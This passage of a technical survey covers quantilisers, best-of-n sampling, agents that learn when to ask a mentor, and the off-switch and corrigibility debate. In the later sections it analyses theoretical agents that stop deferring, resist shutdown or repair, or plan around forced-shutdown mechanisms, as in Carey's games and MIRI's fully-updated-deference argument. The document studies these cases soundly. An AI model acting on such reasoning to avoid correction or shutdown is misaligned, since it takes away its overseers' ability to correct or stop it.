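Here R is the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state to how often the reference policy does, and η is the average penalty that the reference policy might incur. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 5% of its time there, R is at least 5. The formula has the same form as the earlier guarantee, with η in place of k and R in place of 1/q. R compares overall visits instead of individual actions, so it does not multiply with every step.

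Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find the exact policy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Sequential quantilisation is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state, and the penalties must still add up. To cover the trading program, each state would have to include the full record of past trades, which would make the number of states astronomical.

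### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantiliser

Many developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is close to a quantiliser. It makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, which is the quantiliser's bound with q equal to 1/n. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this property in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Under the same bound, best-of-n picks slightly lower-scoring responses on average. With 100 samples, its choice falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, while a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 always chooses from the top 1%.

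Sriraman and Block judge responses by how often people, or a strong model, would prefer them to one from the original model. They prove that if the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary responses correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that uses the same samples. They also propose a variant that penalises responses the original model was unlikely to give, and prove that its performance does not decline as n grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring samples but does not always pick the top one. In its experiments, the softer version helped when the reward model was poor.

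A designer still has to choose n, and researchers have tested a rule for this on real reward models. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-n depends only on the true quality of responses at each percentile of the proxy's ranking, with the most weight on the top. At an n of 64, about half the weight is on the top 1%. Increasing n can make the result worse only if true quality falls at some point as the proxy's ranking rises. Whether it does depends on the proxy's errors. Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality never cause a decline, as in the earlier example of the optimiser's curse. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality and the result falls back to the average. It can fall below the average if the proxy's errors vary most for bad responses.

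Their procedure uses half of the labelled data for a task to check whether the top-ranked responses are worse than average. If they are, it picks a cap on n and uses the other half to test whether the cap helps. The researchers tested the procedure on 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The check reliably predicted where a cap would help, though a simpler measure of ranking accuracy did about as well.

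A reward model can fail much sooner when it lacks information. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the answers without the questions. The share of correct choices peaked at 4 samples and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. When the same model had the questions too, the share peaked at 64 samples, with no statistically clear decline afterwards.

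This is the closest developers come in practice to choosing q based on evidence, but the evidence supports only the values of n they have tested. A flaw in the top one-millionth of responses has almost no effect until n approaches a million, so good results with 32 samples do not show that 10,000 would be safe.

### Agents that aim for a target

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Jobst Heitzig and colleagues remove maximisation altogether. The user gives the agent an "aspiration", a set of acceptable values for one or more measures. The agent plans so that the expected totals fall within that set, and uses separate safety and performance criteria to choose among the plans that qualify. For example, a factory agent might aim to make between 90 and 110 paperclips while using between 2 and 3 kilograms of wire. It never combines these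 measures into a single score, whereas a quantiliser always prefers a higher proxy score among the actions it considers.

An agent with a modest target may still go to extremes to be certain of hitting it, for example by seizing resources in case something goes wrong. The design avoids this by targeting an expected total instead of maximising the chance of success. If the user does specify a chance of success, it should be well below 100%. However, an agent can average 100 paperclips by gambling between 0 and 200. The safety criteria have to exclude plans like that, and without a trusted distribution, nothing limits the harms that those criteria leave out.

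## Asking less and less often without ever stopping

A quantiliser learns first and then limits how far it relies on what it has learned. An agent can also keep learning while it acts. It asks for help often at first and then less and less, so nobody has to declare that it has finished learning.

### What a separate learning phase costs

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out the price of learning first and acting later. Their example is a company choosing between two website layouts. Each visitor sees one layout and brings in a profit that varies at random around that layout's average. Regret is the total profit that the company loses by showing people the worse layout. Over a long enough period, the lowest regret that a strategy can reliably achieve is

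C × ln T / Δ

Here T is the number of visitors, and Δ is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of one visitor's profit. C depends on the strategy and on whether the company knows Δ in advance.

| Strategy | C if Δ is unknown | C if Δ is known |
|---|---|---|
| Test both layouts on a fixed number of visitors, then commit | No fixed number works | 4 |
| Test both until the data are convincing, then commit | 4 | 1 |
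| Keep choosing afresh for every visitor | 2 | 1/2 |

If the company knows Δ, it can cut the regret to a quarter by using the test results to decide when to stop testing. Never committing halves the regret again. When Δ is unknown, never committing also halves the regret.

The last factor of two comes from what the company has to rule out. If it commits to the wrong layout, it loses money on nearly every later visitor, so it needs about ln T units of evidence before it can safely stop testing. One visitor's result gives s²/2 units of evidence against a hypothesis that puts that layout's average s away from its true value. A company that tests both layouts equally has to rule out the possibility that both averages lie at the midpoint, each Δ/2 from its true value. Each pair of visitors then gives Δ²/4 units, so the company needs 4 ln T/Δ² pairs, and each pair costs it Δ. A company that never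 commits shows the better layout to almost everyone, so it learns that layout's average without losing money. Only the worse layout's average remains in doubt, and it would have to be higher by the full Δ to change the choice. Each test of the worse layout gives Δ²/2 units, so half as many tests are enough.

Committing does well over short periods. In simulations with a Δ of 0.2, it began to lose only when there were many more than 250 visitors. The result also assumes that the company tests the layouts equally often before it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) notes that without some restriction like this, a strategy could "explore" forever using the best sequential method, and the distinction would disappear.

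More importantly, the comparison assumes that a mistake costs at most some of one visitor's profit. The best strategy returns to the worse layout about 2 ln T/Δ² times to check that it is still worse. If that layout could bankrupt the company, it shouldn't be tried even once. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that learns only by trying things can't find out which is which in time. It needs some prior knowledge or someone to ask.

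### A mentor and the chance of avoiding catastrophe

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, gives the agent a mentor. By a catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. At each of T steps, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T steps, and regret compares the agent with the mentor:

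regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. This standard is strict because small risks add up over many steps. In the website problem, only the average loss per visitor had to shrink, but here the total risk has to shrink.

Low regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, the agent can do the same with almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to give an AI a task that has no reliably safe mentor.

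The agent never observes payoffs, because the world reveals whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor. To use one answer in more than one situation, it needs some connection between situations, and the paper assumes what it calls local generalisation:

extra risk from copying the mentor's action in a different situation ≤ L × (distance between the two situations)

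L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably need the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption can hold only if the measure of distance puts the two spots far apart.

### How small risks defeat an agent that rarely asks

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. In that case, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

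The proof constructs a hard environment in which situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. There are two actions, and in each section one of them is safe. The other has no risk at the section's edges and a risk of L/(2 × number of sections) at its midpoint. Because both actions are safe at every boundary, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking local generalisation. The mentor's answer about one section therefore gives no information about any other.

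Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly on about 45% of steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

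The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. With a million sections for a million steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have a reasonable chance of surviving. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, a number in between always exists. Knowing L and every future situation in advance would not help the agent.

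### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The environment is hard because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern. The number of sections grows with T, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which each possible pattern of choices matches some policy in the class. Suppose the class consists of all rules of the form "operate if the reading is above some threshold". The threshold can be below or above any single reading, so both choices are possible. With two different readings, a threshold low enough to permit operating at the lower one also permits it at the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the hard environment, the VC dimension of the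 class equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

The positive result holds if the class has a finite VC dimension and situations are not too concentrated in any small region. It also holds when situations arise in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This stricter requirement limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on a good learner. Even the simple threshold rules fail it when readings can take any value between 0 and 1.

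The agent first replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight. At each step, it then does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently, and provisionally adopts one that agrees with the mentor.
2. If it did not ask, it picks a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely. The policy proposes an action.
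3. It searches its stored cases for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If the nearest such case is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm when it does. When the agent acts by itself, the mentor has already taken the same action in a nearby situation, so local generalisation caps the extra risk. Multiplying the number of mistakes by this cap gives the regret. A shorter distance makes each mistake safer but requires more stored cases.

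The best balance depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table applies these formulas to a million steps, with L = 1 and situations at most a distance of 1 apart.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a random question at each step | 10% | 72% |
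| Distance at which a case counts as unfamiliar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |

In one dimension, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is at most one percentage point below the mentor's. In ten dimensions, the guarantee is close to worthless even though the agent asks on most steps. Running it for longer hardly helps, because halving the regret takes about two million times as many steps, compared with 8 times as many in one dimension. Halving the share of steps on which the ten-dimensional agent asks would take more than four trillion times as many.

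Familiar cases have to cover the space of possible situations, which is hard when there are many dimensions. On a line, about 10,000 cases are enough to leave no gap wider than 0.0001, but in ten dimensions about half a million are needed even for a distance of 0.27. These are upper bounds for the worst case, and real situations may cluster in a way that makes the task easier. A real agent would also have to judge distances well enough to recognise reliably when a situation is unlike anything it has asked about, though it would not need to know L or how to describe situations numerically. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare that ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

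### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be of little use. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

The definition of regret matters here. Many earlier results measure regret by how well an agent acts in whatever states it reaches. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell makes no further mistakes, because nothing it does there matters. The new paper instead compares the total rewards the mentor and the agent would get if they started from the same place and ran separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

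The proof starts with any standard learning algorithm designed to receive the right answer after every step. The agent asks the mentor at a random sample of steps and runs the algorithm only on those. Adding the check for unfamiliar situations then turns a good predictor of the mentor into an agent that avoids catastrophe.

The same agent also earns high reward, without any change. Since it never sees payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever they are, and its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular sets of states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of them must end up in much the same states as the mentor. It also takes mostly the same actions there, so it earns nearly the same reward. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment would not guarantee high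 reward, because an agent could avoid catastrophe by standing still.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret and the number of queries over T steps in n dimensions are each at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps in one dimension, that bound is about 32,000, so the agent asks on at most about 3% of steps and falls short of the mentor by an average of at most about 0.03 per step. In ten dimensions, the bound rises to about 534,000. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use because of the number of queries and the computation needed to produce the list of policies. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the need to ask.

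### Agents that ask because their hypotheses disagree

In earlier designs, the agent keeps a posterior over hypotheses about its environment and its mentor. It asks the mentor when the remaining hypotheses disagree in a way that matters, rather than using a measure of distance.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that knows the reward in each state but not where its actions lead. Some actions lead to traps, states from which the agent can never recover the lost reward. An adviser can act on the agent's behalf. The adviser never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least a small chance of choosing the best action.

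The agent regularly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and before each action it checks all the remaining ones. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action in this state, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent lets the adviser act instead.

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser. An adviser who picked at random among the safe actions would meet the conditions, yet the agent's performance approaches that of the best possible policy. The agent also needs little help. If we ignore constants, an agent that looks about a million steps ahead delegates around 32 times and loses about 3% of the maximum reward. But the constants can be enormous. The bound on regret grows faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses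 multiply it by more than 1,000. The proof also requires a finite number of states, but a real agent may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses and places almost no restrictions on the environment. Its agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a share β of its posterior, then finds the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world model and one mentor model and calculates how well the mentor would do. It asks when the mentor would beat the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

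Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any particular event. If the mentor never causes it either, it will probably never happen. The designers need not be able to describe the event or recognise it.

For each event, the proof uses an imaginary model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model more than against the truth. If β is high enough to keep the model in the agent's set, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

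This protection can require the agent to take an enormous number of unlikely models seriously. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 0.01, and the imaginary one is a thousand times less likely. To be 95% sure of avoiding the event, the designers would have to set β to at least 0.9999995. The agent is also equally reluctant to cause harmless or beneficial new events, because the same argument applies to them. The results show that the agent catches up with the mentor and asks less often, but not how long either takes.

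The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the reward and require only that the agent behave like the person it is copying. The agent selects its plausible models of that person with the same kind of rule that Bengio and colleagues later used to select theories of harm. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one model gives the person a 70% chance of choosing A and a 30% chance of choosing B, and another gives 50% to each, the agent chooses A with probability 0.5, chooses B with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining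 probability of 0.2. As the models come to agree, the probability of asking shrinks, and the agent gradually moves from mostly learning to mostly acting.

An experiment tested this on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the travel agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked on about 4% of those. The theory would not have predicted such a good result. If all the models start equally likely, it only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10^50.

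All three designs assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. If the assumption is false, the agent may stop asking while confidently wrong, like any misspecified learner. The distance-based designs avoid computing a posterior, but they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the designer has specified.

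### Learning what the mentor would do

The agents of Plaut and colleagues and the imitator of Cohen and colleagues learn how the mentor acts, not what anyone values. They can therefore copy a human choice without having to interpret it as a preference, a habit or a mistake.

This also means the agent copies the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor is the person who overweights the first score, the agent learns to pick A. Its regret is zero measured against the mentor's choices, but 2 measured against the mentor's own preferences. Asking more often would only make the agent copy the error more accurately.

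The agent also can't infer much about a new option from the mentor's past choices. If the mentor has always picked A from A, B and C, the agent has no basis for deciding what to do when option D appears. An agent that had learned w could work it out, but the imitating agent has to treat the situation as unfamiliar and ask again. Asking takes more of the mentor's time, but it is safer if the agent's estimate of w would have been wrong.

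Kosoy's agent and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can outperform their mentors because the reward gives them another source of information. Kosoy's agent is given the correct reward function, and the pessimistic agent observes its reward at each step. Both approaches therefore take as given what preference elicitation is meant to discover. If the reward is only a proxy, the mentor can keep the agent away from traps and unprecedented events, but the agent may still pursue the wrong thing within those limits.

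The mentor must also know enough to be worth asking. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a disaster only because they would never think of the plan that leads to it. Such people are safe to imitate, but they might not object if an agent showed them the plan. This is a reason for the agent to ask the mentor what to do, as these designs require, rather than whether its own idea is acceptable.

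### Tests of agents that ask for help

Experiments have mostly tested whether agents ask at the right moments, which the theorems assume they do. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained "novice" programs on tasks that included grid puzzles and video games. They then moved each novice to unfamiliar versions of its tasks, where it could hand control to an expert for a penalty and take it back later. The novices had never worked with an expert.

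The researchers compared 23 ways of learning when to hand over, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy trained directly on the test conditions. To choose between candidate policies without access to the expert, the researchers simulated handovers on the training tasks, using a deliberately weakened novice as the novice and the real novice as the expert. This worked well, and they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the policies that the methods considered.

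Language models have a related weakness. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five necessary details from each or made them unclear. The models could ask a simulated human for help, but it answered only questions about one of these details. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

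| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scoring makes the fall steeper, because a model has to fill every gap to pass. A model with an 80% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill them all only 41% of the time. But both models fell well short of 80% on the database tasks, where Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 only 23%. Nearly half of both models' questions missed the point. Newer models may err in the other direction, as GPT-6 Astra did in the group-decision problems.

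When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions up front, after reading the database task but without exploring the database, the share of gaps it filled fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only after the work began, so a rule for when to stop asking would have had little evidence to use before then.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for asking relevant questions and filling gaps. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task improved its performance on the other. Neither this benchmark nor the one with novices and experts follows a single agent through a long deployment, so they do not show whether an agent asks less often as it learns.

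To know when to stop asking, an agent would have to judge its own reliability. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a model makes a prediction, then either acts on it or hands the case to a person. If a mistake is ten times as bad as taking up a person's time, and the person is always right, the model should hand over any case where its chance of being right is below 90%. The models tested misjudged how often they were right, and they varied widely in how often they handed cases over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and hands over when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The paper proves a regret bound that depends on how accurate those estimates are. Its simulations confirm that the method fails when the estimates are poor, and it leaves open whether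 current language models' estimates are good enough.

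## Deferring to people after the learning has run out

An agent that defers to people only when it is unsure will defer less often as its confidence grows. It can also become less willing to let people switch it off. Almost any objective gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve little once it is off. Uncertainty about the objective can outweigh that reason if the agent treats a person pressing the off switch as evidence about what that person wants.

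Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and an agent both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is. The office-supplies robot example is an assistance game.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent three choices about a single action. It can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

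Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average. A faultless person would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring is worth 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the value of the information in the person's decision. It equals the agent's expected loss from acting alone, which is a 0.4 chance of losing 10.

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
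|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the agent learns. When the agent's probability that the action is good reaches 0.99, the advantage is only 0.1. If the person errs 5% of the time, the harm from those errors outweighs that advantage, so the agent acts without deferring.

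An agent therefore has a threshold for when to stop deferring, even if nobody wrote one. With these payoffs, an agent that favours the action defers only while it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. Making a bad action more harmful lowers the threshold but does not remove it. If a bad action had a payoff of −1,000 instead of −10, the agent would go on deferring to the person who errs 5% of the time until it put the chance of harm below about one in 1,900.

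For an agent whose beliefs about the action's utility follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess, and s measures how much more readily the person allows the action as its utility rises. Learning reduces σ², which shrinks the first term towards zero. If the person sometimes errs, the second term remains, so a well-informed agent eventually does better by ignoring the switch.

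Sometimes people would want an agent not to defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch. Designers could keep an agent deferring by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in the researchers' simulations this made the agent less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Misleading answers, costs and repeated decisions

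A much lower error rate can end deference when the agent is confident and a mistake would be mild. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a user, Alice. It thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a faultless Alice first raises that to 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant should book without asking. Her answers might mislead because of a bad line, lying or self-deception.

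Neth explains why this is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts on average. The theorem covers an agent that hears the answer and then chooses freely, whereas an agent that defers must obey. It therefore gives an agent a reason to listen to people, but not to let them decide. With 2% of answers misleading, hearing Alice's answer doesn't lower the assistant's expected utility, because it would book regardless of what she said. Obeying her would lower it by about 0.3.

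Some agents may not even want to listen to people. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that is unsure whether it will update its beliefs correctly may also avoid information, and correct updating is computationally intractable in general.

Asking people for their preferences can make them look less reliable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider surveys that force people to choose between two options they cannot compare. A person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes everyone can rank all options will take the reversal for a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the agent must allow for incomplete preferences.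 They also prove that when people are fallible, an agent stays under supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what they want. A system that makes a single best prediction, as standard neural networks do, does not meet this condition.

The original game also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. In the table, an agent at 0.99 gains 0.1 by deferring to a faultless person, so it would act alone if the penalty for asking were larger than that. In a game of 100 rounds, an agent that proposes one action and hears "shut off" learns only that this action is bad, so it does better by staying on and proposing another. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", removes the incentive to stay on, because "shut off" then implies that no other action is worth trying.

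Freedman and Gleave add that the disobedient agents in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out the plan the person has just rejected. An agent can thus fall short of strict obedience without causing a disaster, at least while it still believes what people tell it.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Researchers at MIRI object that uncertainty gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an agent that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off.

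Suppose the agent could produce 30 units of value by pursuing the right theory and nothing by pursuing a wrong one. People working without the agent would produce 12, whichever theory was right.

- If the agent picks a theory at random, it expects 10.
- If it accepts shutdown and leaves people to pursue their own aims, it expects 12.
- If it stays on, finds out which theory is right and then acts, it expects 30.

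When only the first two options are available, the agent accepts shutdown, which is the hope behind assistance games. The third option defeats that hope. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

The agent already expects 30 from staying on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start, before it finishes learning. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints MIRI's account of the problem, describes an agent that works out where its learning will end and then ignores people who say the learning process has gone wrong. The agent would also resist any repair to the process, because a different process would lead it to different conclusions.

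Designers might try to make the uncertainty permanent by giving the agent theories that no evidence can tell apart. Once the agent had gathered all the evidence it could, it would act on the average of the remaining theories, as the office-supplies robot does after its learning phase. It would also lose its reason to accept shutdown. If people can achieve 12 under every theory by acting differently depending on which is true, their behaviour is evidence the agent can learn from. If they can achieve 12 by doing the same thing in every case, a more capable agent could probably do that thing at least as well.

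*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces a debate about the argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky says that the agent stops exploring well before it is certain, once further evidence isn't worth the time and resources needed to obtain it. At that point, this agent stops both asking people questions and deferring to them.

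### If the learning ends in the right place

Russell replies that the example is contrived, because the agent could become sure of something so bad only if its designers had given every other theory a probability of zero. He argues that with a broader prior, the agent would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. It would even ask before continuing to observe, unless it was certain that observing was harmless.

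Russell also argues that the agent need not be exactly right. The prior might leave out people's true utility function but include a close approximation. If maximising the approximation gives people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the agent. In the example, if the agent is right about the 30, people lose 18 by switching it off. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes an agent like this as "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means willing to accept correction.

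Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write down a learning rule that ends so close to the truth. He thinks any rule people now know how to state would settle on an average far from human values, and that maximising that average would destroy everything people care about. The two disagree about whether anyone has a good learning rule, but they agree about what would follow from one.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, answers that Russell's defence assumes the hard part has been solved. Many researchers want agents that accept correction because they do not expect to find a learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data. Accepting correction was supposed to let them do without such a procedure, which it cannot do if it works only after they have found one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about unlimited observation gives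 their pessimism some support.

Christiano sees more promise in a modest version, which he attributes to Russell. Cognitive science might improve fast enough that, at each stage, the best model of people is good enough for the AI systems of the time. That could work as a stopgap, but people would have to replace the agent's model when they had a better one, and a fully updated agent would resist this.

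Suppose the person who overweights the first score lives with A for a month and then asks for C instead. The agent, still certain that w is 0.8, calculates that obeying would make them worse off by 2, when it would actually make them better off by 2. The agent will attribute the request to human error because it has already ruled out the explanation that would make the request reasonable.

### Carey's faulty agents

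*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games in which the programmers may have made a mistake. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and can advise the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the agent's reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. An agent with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person says and whatever it learns.

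In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the action is harmful. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, and since the person can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, the game has a negative value however well they play. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from using it. The proof that agents defer assumes a correct posterior, which this agent doesn't have.

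Carey then tries several repairs. The table shows the best expected result the person can achieve with each.

| Design | Best expected result |
|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Negative |
| The code forces it to obey | 0.9 |
| The code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the situation where people can give the order | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0, because working agents shut down too |
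| As above, with compensation equal to what it would lose by shutting down | Positive if avoiding the order costs the agent a little, but not if it gains a little |

The forced shutdown works because it bypasses everything the agent has learned. It fails when the agent can plan around it, for example by finding another use for the parts of its shutdown mechanism. Compensating the agent makes the result depend on trivial differences in the drawbacks of each option.

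Carey also examines a proposal in which the agent obeys people for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted their instructions. If the predictions were accurate, it starts acting on its own judgement, and otherwise it keeps obeying for ever. The agent can wrongly pass this test if its software fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. The agent then sees people apparently choosing the same action every time, so it scores its predictions as perfect and takes the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down.

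Carey recommends a small shutdown module, separate from the value learner and simple enough for people to verify. It should work even if the reward function, the prior and the list of actions are all wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not show how to achieve it.

### When the person knows less than the agent

In the off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the deletion program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

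| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

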